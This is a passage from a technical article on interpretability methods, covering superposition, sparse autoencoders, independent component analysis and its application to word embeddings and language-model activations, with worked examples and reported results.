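| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With at most one feature active, the codes are exact, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two active, the correct two codes are nonzero, but each is one half instead of 1. A slower method that finds the non-negative code with the smallest sum among those that reconstruct the activation exactly would return the correct (1, 1, 0). With all three equally active, the activation is zero, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this from an empty input.

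Sparsity makes these failures rare. If each feature is active independently on 10% of tokens, about one in ten tokens with an active feature has more than one. At 1%, it is about one in a hundred.

Packing more features into the plane also creates positive interference, which can only be removed with a threshold above zero. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates superposition with five features arranged as a regular pentagon. When feature 1 is active, its dot product is 0.31 with each of its two neighbors and −0.81 with each of the other two features. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU sets the neighbors' codes to zero, but it also lowers feature 1's code to 0.69, so the encoder has to multiply its output by 1/0.69 to compensate.

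Combinations of features are harder to recover in the pentagon than in the triangle. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points along feature 2 with length 0.62, so the encoder detects feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3. Searching for the smallest code would give the same wrong answer, since a single code of 0.62 reproduces the activation with a smaller total than two codes of 1.

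### Superposition in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether training leads a network to arrangements like these. The input is a list x of N feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list to d numbers with a matrix W, and then has to rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss weights the error on each feature by an importance that the researchers chose. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

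With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network kept only the five most important features, much as PCA would. The ReLU network did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by pairing features and representing the two in each pair as opposite directions.

Shi and colleagues show why such a pair can reduce error. Suppose one dimension is available for two features, each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing only one feature gives an expected squared error of p from the other. Storing one as +1 and the other as −1, and reading them with two ReLUs, fails only when both are active, which gives an expected error of 2p². Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.01, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. A linear readout of the shared dimension never explains more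 than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues also measured the fraction of a dimension each feature takes up. For unit-length directions, this fraction is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. It is ½ in an opposite pair and ⅖ in a pentagon. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many features clustered at these fractions. They suspect the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model, but expect superposition to be more general.

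According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), these results and the problem of polysemantic neurons prompted researchers to apply dictionary learning methods such as SAEs to language models.

### What theory guarantees in higher dimensions

The plane exaggerates the interference. N unit vectors in d dimensions must include a pair whose overlap is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. It is ½ for three directions in a plane, which the triangle attains, and 0.02 for 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. If 20 features are active and each overlaps with an inactive one by 0.02, the total interference is at most 0.4, or around 0.09 if the signs are random. *Math for AI safety* notes that for any fixed limit on the overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

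Having room for the directions doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover the active features from their sum. Donoho and Elad showed that, when the dictionary is known and no two directions overlap by more than μ, a code is the sparsest possible one if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries. An overlap limit of 0.02 allows up to 25 active features. In the triangle, μ is ½ and the condition covers only one. There, f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, so a single negative code can replace two positive ones. Requiring non-negative codes rules this out, which is why the search for the smallest code succeeded on that pair.

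The width that a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Suppose s of N features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that methods that search for a sparse code need a width of around s log(N/s), given a suitable dictionary. A single linear map that reads every feature to a fixed accuracy needs a width that grows almost as fast as s². If 50 of 100,000 features are active, and ignoring constants, s log(N/s) is 380 and s² is 2,500. There is no such general formula for an SAE encoder, which is a linear map followed by a threshold, because its success depends on which features tend to be active together.

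Finding an unknown dictionary is harder than using a known one. ICA assumes that activations have the form x = As, where the entries of s, the sources, are independent and the columns of A are the feature directions. Comon proved in 1994 that if A is square and invertible, the data determine A, up to the order and scale of its columns, exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. With two Gaussian sources, A is ambiguous because some mixtures of them are also independent and Gaussian.

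*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) studies ICA with more sources than dimensions. Eriksson and Koivunen showed that if no source is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix A if and only if no two of its columns lie on the same line. Three independent features at 120 degrees meet this condition, so the failure in the plane comes from the algorithm and its contrast function. Two features pointing in opposite directions do not meet it, since they lie on the same line. ICA cannot tell a positive code on one from a negative code on the other, but a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU can, because its codes are never negative.

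A single Gaussian source can make the directions ambiguous. Wang and Seigal give an example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and a Gaussian source along (1, 1), and construct different sources that produce the same data with (1, 2) in place of (1, 1). They prove that for generic directions this ambiguity cannot arise if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources, which is about 131,000 at width 512. They also point out that when the sources outnumber the dimensions, recovering them requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, even if A is known.

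The usual algorithms cannot use these theorems. Whitening turns a square A into a rotation, so ICA only has to search through rotations, but *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) explains that this fails when A has more columns than rows. Wang and Seigal's algorithm decomposes the array of all fourth-order cumulants, which has about 69 billion entries at width 512. The algorithm would fail on the triangle at any scale, because every rotation of the triangle gives the same array.

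Guarantees that an SAE will recover the true features depend heavily on assumptions about the data. Shi and colleagues cite one analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse, and another that guarantees recovery for a modified SAE under a specific model of how activations are generated. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations satisfy these assumptions.

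Semi-NMF can also use more than d directions, although researchers usually fit it with few components, partly because of its memory demands. In the triangle example, it needs three directions because non-negative combinations of two vectors cannot reach all three features. But any three vectors that surround the origin can rebuild every point in the plane with non-negative codes, so a slightly rotated triangle fits just as well. Recovering the true directions requires a sparsity constraint that allows only one nonzero code per activation.

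### The limits of adding more directions

An SAE with more latents than dimensions can still have fewer latents than the layer has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE mixes correlated features. In one toy case, the SAE has a single latent and there are two features with perpendicular directions. The more general feature is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with the more specific one on another 10%.

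If the latent points along the general feature, the SAE misses the specific one and its average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent to 0.96 of the general feature and 0.29 of the specific one lowers the error to 0.07. PCA without mean subtraction would give the same direction, so a narrow SAE can merge features that vary together, as PCA does. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this case, because the specific feature never appears without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent activate more often. When two features are correlated but can each appear alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing.

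To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, then continued training the enlarged and original versions on 250 million tokens. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift to remove that part. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the most movement in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement fell sharply as width increased but stayed above the random baseline even at 65,536 latents, about 28 times the width of the layer. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an existing latent for the attribute that links to them.

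Making the SAE wider brings other problems. One is feature absorption, in which a latent for, say, US cities fails to activate on Detroit because a more specific latent activates instead. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) also reports that SAEs split what looks like one concept into many latents, both in GPT-2 and in toy models.

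SAEs trained on the same data also differ from one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, and most latents reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. This percentage is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's because the model, layer type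 and dictionary size all differ.

Removing the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace, as PCA components with equal eigenvalues do. These results make the stable latents more credible as features, but a latent can appear in every run and still be wrong, because hedging biases the SAE in the same way each time.

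The directions in an SAE can overlap less than they ordinarily do. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, added a penalty on the squared overlaps between the 65,536 directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They then inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, froze its dictionary and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not differ significantly from that of a version whose SAE was trained without the penalty.

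They also swapped latents for first names while the model solved problems. For example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" produced a solution about Aquaman with the correct answer, 624. Such swaps had fewer side effects when the penalty was stronger. However, the language model had adapted to the dictionary, so the swaps' success does not show that the original model's features were nearly orthogonal. It also does not support a basis of d directions, since the dictionary is still 28 times overcomplete.

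### Evidence that a layer is in superposition

Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover the value of every feature to a stated accuracy. To support the claim that a layer has more features than dimensions, the decoder must recover more than d features to that accuracy.

Most of the evidence researchers cite falls short of this. Polysemantic neurons can arise when feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neuron axes. A successful probe or steering experiment supports one direction at a time and doesn't show how many there are. A large SAE with many interpretable latents is also weak evidence, because SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points during training score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

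A direct test would start with more than d labeled properties, so at least 769 for a layer of width 768. None should be a fixed combination of the others; otherwise, "French", "German" and "French or German" would count as three features. The researcher would fit directions and a decoder on one set of texts and check every property on another, with an untrained network as a control. Removing each direction while the model runs would then show whether later layers use it. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

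The case for superposition is strongest where words enter and leave the model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which this crowding makes the loss fall in proportion to one over the width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But they treated tokens as the features and examined only the output matrix, so their results provide little evidence about the layers in between. Earlier work on word vectors, also covered in the survey, showed that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for those meanings, which sparse coding can recover.

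*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring superposition in any layer by estimating an effective number of features from the entropy of SAE activations and dividing it by the number of neurons. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models with known features, the SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected values. In a language model, the measure depends on the SAE having found the right features, so feature splitting and hedging would distort the count.

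The triangle example suggests an easier check for a single labeled feature, which is to compare a linear readout with one that applies a threshold to the same projection. When 90% of the feature values were zero, the linear readout explained 69% of the variance and the ReLU readout explained all of it. Interference from overlapping features would produce a gap like this, but so could a feature that the layer encodes nonlinearly for some other reason.

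## Fitting ICA: the algorithm and its axes in word embeddings

ICA can return at most d directions, but when that is enough, it can find directions that PCA mixes together. Engineers developed it to separate sound sources, such as two people talking at once near two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices without knowing the weights. Much of the early evidence that it also works on language comes from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that often appear near it.

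### Two mixed sources

Suppose an activation contains two independent features with strengths s₁ and s₂. Each strength is zero on eight tokens in nine, and otherwise +3 or −3 with equal probability, so it has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 6. The feature directions are not perpendicular:

x = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(0.6, 0.8)

ICA first subtracts the mean, which is already zero here. PCA then finds the directions (2, 1)/√5, with variance 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with variance 0.4. The first direction lies midway between the two features and responds equally to both, while the second responds to them with opposite signs. Neither direction isolates a feature, even though there are only two features in two dimensions.

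The second step is whitening, which divides the two PCA codes by their standard deviations, 1.26 and 0.63. In the new coordinates, the feature directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation. With 300 dimensions, whitening cuts the number of unknowns from 90,000 to 44,850.

The third step is to find the rotation. Along an axis at angle θ to the first feature, the projection is s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and its excess kurtosis is

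6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is 6 along either feature and falls to 3 at 45 degrees, where the PCA axes lie. ICA chooses the axes with the highest value, and undoing the whitening maps them back to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The method works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian projections are the unmixed ones.

### The FastICA update

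Most researchers search for the rotation with FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain in detail. For whitened activations z, the algorithm starts from a random vector w of length one and repeats two operations:

w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

w = w⁺ / ‖w⁺‖

Here E is the average over the data and g is the derivative of a contrast function G, whose average measures how far a projection is from Gaussian. The update approximates Newton's method, so it has no step size to tune. The iteration stops when w and its previous value point along the same line.

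Let w have coordinates p and q along the two whitened feature directions in the example. With G(u) = u⁴/4, which amounts to using kurtosis, the update gives w⁺ = (6p³, 6q³), so each step cubes the ratio q/p. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), the ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004, so three steps nearly isolate the first feature. If w starts at exactly p = q, which is the first PCA axis, it stays there, but the slightest deviation is enough for it to move away.

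Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. In a million samples, one value 30 standard deviations from the mean raises it by 0.81. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend contrast functions that grow more slowly:

| Contrast G(u) | Derivative g(u) | Effect of a very large u |
|---|---|---|
| u⁴/4 | u³ | Dominates the average |
| log cosh u | tanh u | Levels off at 1 |
| −exp(−u²/2) | u exp(−u²/2) | Falls to almost nothing |

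One way to find several components is to run the update for one vector at a time, subtracting its projections onto the vectors already found. Another is to update all the vectors together, as the rows of a matrix W, and replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W after each step, which keeps the rows perpendicular without favoring any of them.

Rotating whitened Gaussian data doesn't change its distribution, so no rotation is better than another. In the FastICA update, E[z g(wᵀz)] then equals E[g′(wᵀz)]w for every w, which makes w⁺ zero. The two terms don't cancel exactly in a finite sample, so FastICA can still return a full set of axes, but sampling noise determines them.

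Even a perfect fit does not determine the sign, scale or order of the components. Doubling s₁ while halving its direction vector leaves the activation unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both or listing the components in another order. By convention, every component has unit variance, which fixes the scale. ICA has no counterpart to PCA's ranking by variance, so researchers have to choose an order.

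Real data may not be a mixture of independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among uncorrelated components, maximizing total non-Gaussianity is equivalent to minimizing mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the components are independent. ICA is therefore still a search for the least dependent axes, even when there are no true sources to recover.

### Axes in word embeddings

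Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, trained 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings on 17 million words of English. They drew 100,000 words in proportion to their frequency, then added less common ones until the sample covered 30,000 different words. They ran FastICA with the log cosh contrast for up to 10,000 iterations.

They measured each axis's skewness, the average cube of the component's codes, which is positive when the long tail is on the positive side. They then reversed every axis with negative skewness and sorted the axes from most to least skewed. The highest-scoring words on one axis included "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another included "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also scored high on an axis for Italian things, and "kurosawa" scored high on the axes for film and Japan.

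They compared ICA with three other rotations of the same whitened vectors: PCA, ZCA (which stays as close as possible to the original coordinates), and varimax, a rotation from factor analysis. For each axis, they took the five words with the highest values and an intruder, a word from the axis's lower half that ranks in the top tenth of some other axis. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the score depends only on which words rank highest on each axis.

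They also tested how few components can represent a word. For each word, they kept the k largest component values, set the rest to zero, and used the result to complete analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to …". An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest.

| Rotation | Intruder distance ratio | Analogies, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
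| ZCA | 1.04 | 0% | 10% | 48% | 54% |
| PCA | 1.13 | 2% | 13% | 48% | 54% |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 7% | 18% | 49% | 54% |
| ICA | 1.57 | 18% | 37% | 52% | 54% |

With ten components, ICA kept about two thirds of the full accuracy and PCA about a quarter. By 100 components, the difference had almost disappeared. A few axes can represent what a word is about, but they preserve much less of its grammar. On analogies about the capitals of common countries, ten ICA components gave 90% accuracy, against 97% with all 300. On past-tense analogies, they gave 17%, against 40%.

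On whitened data, varimax is almost equivalent to ICA with kurtosis as its contrast, which maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the codes. Its lower scores may therefore be due to a few extreme words, whose influence log cosh limits.

### Matching axes across languages and models

Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, with 50,000 words each. The embeddings came from fastText, another method for training static word vectors. They used about 12,000 English-Spanish translation pairs to compute the correlation between every English axis and every Spanish axis. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation, set them aside and repeated this with the rest. The matched axes covered topics such as first names, plants, and ships and the sea. Picking the highest correlations will produce some good matches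 in any data, but PCA axes matched the same way aligned less well.

To test how much the languages share, the researchers matched the axes and then looked up each English word's nearest neighbor in another language. Averaged over five European languages, the neighbor was the correct translation 19% of the time with ICA and 1% with PCA. A linear map trained on translation pairs reached 85%. ICA used the pairs only to match axes, so 19% is impressive, but it is far from showing that the axes are universal.

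ICA was more robust to linear distortion than one of the trained methods, a rotation fitted to translation pairs. When the researchers applied a different random linear map to each language's vectors, the rotation's score fell from 85% to 19%, while ICA's stayed at 19%. Whitening undoes any invertible linear distortion except for a rotation, and the search for non-Gaussian axes then finds the remaining rotation.

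To compare fastText with a transformer, they ran ICA on 100,000 token vectors from BERT, an early language model of width 768, and matched 300 of the resulting axes to the fastText ones. BERT's vectors depend on context, so on its axis for ships and the sea, "shore" scored high where it meant the edge of the sea and close to zero in "shore up".

They did the same for 100,000 photographs in five pretrained image models, linking images to words through the names of the photographs' categories. One axis was strong for pictures of bottles and beer and also for the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine". One of the models had been trained to match images with text, so some alignment was to be expected, but two models without that training also aligned well. The evidence for BERT and images consists mostly of correlation plots and selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence for languages.

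### Word-intruder tests

A high distance ratio doesn't guarantee that a reader can see what an axis's top words have in common. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested whether the words have a recognizable connection by using the word-intruder test. A judge sees four words from one end of a component and one from the end of another, and must pick out the intruder. They fitted ICA to 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings and tested both ends of every component. Random guessing would find about 205 of the 1,024 intruders.

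| Judge | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 317 | Not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | Not tested | 524 |

The two language models had to find the intruder in at least three of five word orders. PCA did slightly worse than the original coordinates, probably because its first components contain most of the information and the later ones are noise.

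Usually only one end of an ICA component has a clear meaning, so a score of about half of the 1,024 ends is close to the most one could expect. Averaged over several fits, about 361 of the 512 components were one-sided, meaning that more than 70% of the words for which the component was the strongest lay at the same end. Musil and Mareček suspect that the others mostly contain noise.

The components did not always correspond to general concepts. In embeddings trained mainly on news, one component grouped the surnames of famous people called David, and another grouped abbreviations for members of the US Congress. In embeddings trained on fiction, ranking words by the product of their codes on a sound component and an animal component put "growl", "barking" and "purr" at the top. This suggests that the components combine meaningfully, though the published combinations are hand-picked.

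### Dependence between independent components

ICA makes its components uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Suppose the values of two components are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Their correlation is zero, but whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero.

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures this dependence in 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings using the average product of two squared codes, E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²). This average is 1 for independent components with unit variance. It is above 1 when the components tend to be strong on the same words and below 1 when they tend to be strong on different words.

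| Top words of the two axes | E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) | Words with high codes on both |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins / acid, hydrogen | 2.323 | ribose, deoxyribose |
| greek, athens / goddess, gods | 1.997 | demeter, hephaestus |
| dishes, sauce / beer, ale | 1.927 | Not listed |
| dishes, sauce / statesman, astronomer | 0.990 | Not listed |

To check whether dependent axes are related in meaning, they took 100 axes and paired each with its most dependent partner and with a random one from the least dependent 30%. GPT-4o mini judged the most dependent partner more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the random one in 27%. With the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

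These results are evidence against ICA's model, taken literally, in which a word's vector is a sum of independent features. They are weaker evidence against using ICA as an interpretability tool. One would expect axes for Greece and gods to be active together on "Demeter", and forcing them to be independent could make both harder to interpret.

### Signs of a bad fit

FastICA may reach its iteration limit before it converges, with some components still changing direction, but the fit can still be useful. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' English embeddings, the distance ratio was 1.42 after 100 iterations and 1.55 after 10,000, so most of the advantage over PCA appeared within the first 100 iterations.

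A second warning sign is that the axes change between runs with different random starting points. The Icasso procedure runs ICA several times, groups similar components into clusters, and scores each cluster by the average absolute correlation between its components minus their average absolute correlation with components outside it. The cluster for a component that reappears in every run scores close to 1.

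Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied Icasso to ten ICA runs on 300-dimensional fastText embeddings. Of the 300 clusters in each language, 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese scored above 0.8. Starting from the reliable axes, they found 47 groups that matched across languages, 26 of them across all three. The shared axes in the earlier cross-language comparison are therefore probably real for some topics, but many axes from a single run would not appear in another.

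Other studies found ICA more stable. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average stability across eight ICA fits for each combination of dataset and embedding model. Musil and Mareček found that a large proportion of components in one run had exactly one close match in another. None of these studies gives a stability figure that applies to other data, so ICA is worth refitting from several starting points, and ideally on fresh samples too.

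Near-Gaussian components are a third sign. ICA returns as many components as the researcher requests, and if the data contain fewer non-Gaussian directions, the remaining components are noise. These components are also the most likely to change between runs, since all rotations of a Gaussian subspace fit equally well. In the fastText embeddings for the seven languages, every axis had positive excess kurtosis, with medians from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English.

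High kurtosis does not guarantee a good component either. A component active on only one of n samples has a kurtosis of about n, and ICA can find such directions by chance when there are too many dimensions for the amount of data. Yamagiwa and colleagues had 50,000 words for 300 dimensions and considered this risk low. Fitting ICA to Gaussian noise of the same size would show how much non-Gaussianity it can find by chance.

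### From word vectors to transformers

A static embedding gives "shore" the same vector in every sentence, but a transformer's activation for the word changes with context, so ICA has to find axes for the context as well as the word. In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) avoided this problem in two Llama 3 models by placing each of 250,000 words in the prompt "The meaning of the word …" and recording one vector per word at layer 8. They used PCA to reduce these vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions before running ICA.

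In the larger model, more than 20 of the 512 components corresponded to languages, more than 15 to geographical categories, and more than 40 to programming. This shows that meaningful axes can appear inside a large transformer. But the fixed prompt removed nearly all variation in context, and the PCA step discarded low-variance directions that might have mattered. GPT-4o named the components from their top words, and nobody tested whether the names predicted anything.

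In *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), some ICA components of a vision-language model's residual stream responded to types of object and others to positions in the image. Position has no counterpart in a static word embedding. ICA also has to fit such additional properties into the same d axes.

The choice of sample also matters more for activations than for static word vectors. A vocabulary list contains each word once, whereas running text contains "the" thousands of times. If a feature is active on a fraction f of samples with a fixed strength and random sign, its kurtosis is 1/f. Changing the sample changes f, and therefore which directions look least Gaussian. Even for static vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues tried several frequency weightings and got the best results when common words had more weight.

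ICA can also produce a component that mostly tracks word frequency. One such component in Oyama and colleagues' work had "s", "and" and "was" as its top words. In transformers, massive activations also distort the covariance matrix used for whitening. Liu and Han ran standard FastICA on a million raw activations per layer of GPT-2 Small, and it met its convergence criterion in only two of the 12 layers.

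## Fitting ICA to the residual stream of a language model

Liu and Han built ICA Lens, a fitting procedure with tools for inspecting the results, to overcome FastICA's convergence problems and see how much interpretable structure ICA can find before anyone trains an SAE. Fitting ICA could take far less data and compute than training SAEs. An ICA fit for one layer uses a million activations, while each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on 4–16 billion tokens. Gemma Scope as a whole required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

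They fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The activations came from random positions in 10,000 documents sampled from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens and ran the model on the whole shortened document, so each activation reflects the text before its token. They also fitted ICA to each model's embedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary item.

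### Three repairs to FastICA

After each update, FastICA computes one minus the absolute cosine between a component's old and new vectors. With a threshold of 0.0001, a component counts as stable if it turned by less than about 0.8 degrees. The standard rule requires every component to pass, so a single vector that keeps oscillating can prevent a fit with 768 components from converging.

The massive activations that distort whitening are one source of trouble, and a few components that converge very slowly or oscillate are another. ICA Lens makes three changes:

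1. It divides each activation by its own length before centring and whitening.
2. If the strict rule fails within the iteration limit, it accepts the fit when 95% of the components are stable. It keeps the other components but flags them as unstable.
3. If that fails too, it halves the number of components and fits again, down to a minimum of 16.

Liu and Han tested the first two changes on different amounts of data. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

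| Activations per layer | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalized | 95% fallback, raw | 95% fallback, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. Part of the gain comes from the looser standard, since up to 38 of 768 components can still be moving in an accepted fit. Under the strict rule, normalization alone raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8.

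Convergence does not guarantee a good fit. ICA converged on nine layers with only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, which is too few to rule out directions that arise by chance. A component that has converged may also fail to reappear in another run.

The third change also has a drawback, because standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the leading principal components during whitening, which discards the directions with the least variance. Many layers converged at full width, but the procedure probably halved the number of components at least once in most of Gemma's layers. Liu and Han later sampled 47 of Gemma's residual-stream components at random, and none had an index above 890, although the model's width is 2,304.

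Later releases use the full width in every layer. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists 768 components for each of the 12 layers, fitted to about 5.5 million activations with 20 iterations per layer. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, with 50 iterations per layer. The identical iteration counts across layers suggest that fitting stopped at a preset limit, and neither model card gives convergence figures, so these fits are not clearly better than those in the original study.

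### The reading map and the writing map

Let u be an activation after normalization and centring. ICA Lens computes its scores s with the reading map R:

s = Ru, where R = WK

K is the whitening matrix and W is the rotation that FastICA finds. The scores on each component have a variance of 1, so a score of −20 is 20 standard deviations below that component's mean.

The writing map D goes in the other direction, from scores to activations:

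u ≈ Ds, where D = R⁺

R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R. When there are as many components as dimensions, R⁺ is the ordinary inverse and the reconstruction is exact. Each column of D is the direction that raises one score and leaves the others unchanged.

Removing a component therefore means subtracting its writing direction multiplied by its score. With the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2.2, 1.6) has scores of 1 and 2. Subtracting 2·(0.6, 0.8) leaves (1, 0), so the second score becomes zero and the first stays at 1. Moving straight down to (2.2, 0) would also make the second score zero, but it would raise the first to 2.2.

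With fewer components than dimensions, D reconstructs only part of the activation, so an edit loses the rest unless the missing part is added back. Both maps also work on normalized activations, so an edit to the running model has to restore the original length.

### Kurtosis and context

At each layer, Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of projections onto ICA's reading directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and those onto ICA directions had the heaviest.

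The high kurtosis of ICA components mainly confirms that the optimization worked. The heavy tails of the SAE directions are more informative because nothing in SAE training rewards kurtosis. They support the idea that non-Gaussianity is a sign of useful structure.

The comparison also understates how selective SAEs are. An SAE uses its decoder directions to reconstruct activations, and projecting activations onto one of them picks up interference from every other latent whose direction overlaps with it. The SAE's actual codes are zero on most tokens, so their kurtosis can be much higher than that of the projections.

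A component with high kurtosis might detect only one particular word. To measure how much context a component needs, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), which they compute as follows.

1. Find the component's strongest example, and collect all examples with the same sign and more than half its score. There are usually about 20.
2. For each example, run the model on the last token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11.
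3. Record the shortest stretch of text for which the component has its original sign and ranks among the 15 strongest at the final token. If there is none, record 11.
4. Average these lengths over the examples.

In GPT-2, a component for the word "after" has an ERF of 1, one for references to a spokesperson has 5.3, and one for repeated section headers has 7.7. Early layers contain mostly components with a small ERF, and later layers contain more components that depend on context. The components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

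Components with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller ERFs, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This may explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents with higher kurtosis got better automated interpretability scores. If a component responds to a word or short phrase, a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern. Kurtosis may therefore partly measure how easy a component is to explain from short excerpts, which is weak evidence of how much the component matters to the model.

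### Can people label the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 random components from each model, including its embedding layer, for a human audit. They sampled only from converged components, so the results do not cover the unstable ones. Expert annotators labeled the side of each component that contained its strongest example. They studied examples, proposed a label, wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fit.

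| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. In 87 cases the component responded mainly to a word or short phrase. Others responded to broader patterns, such as Turkish text, immigration policy or a reference back to one of two alternatives.

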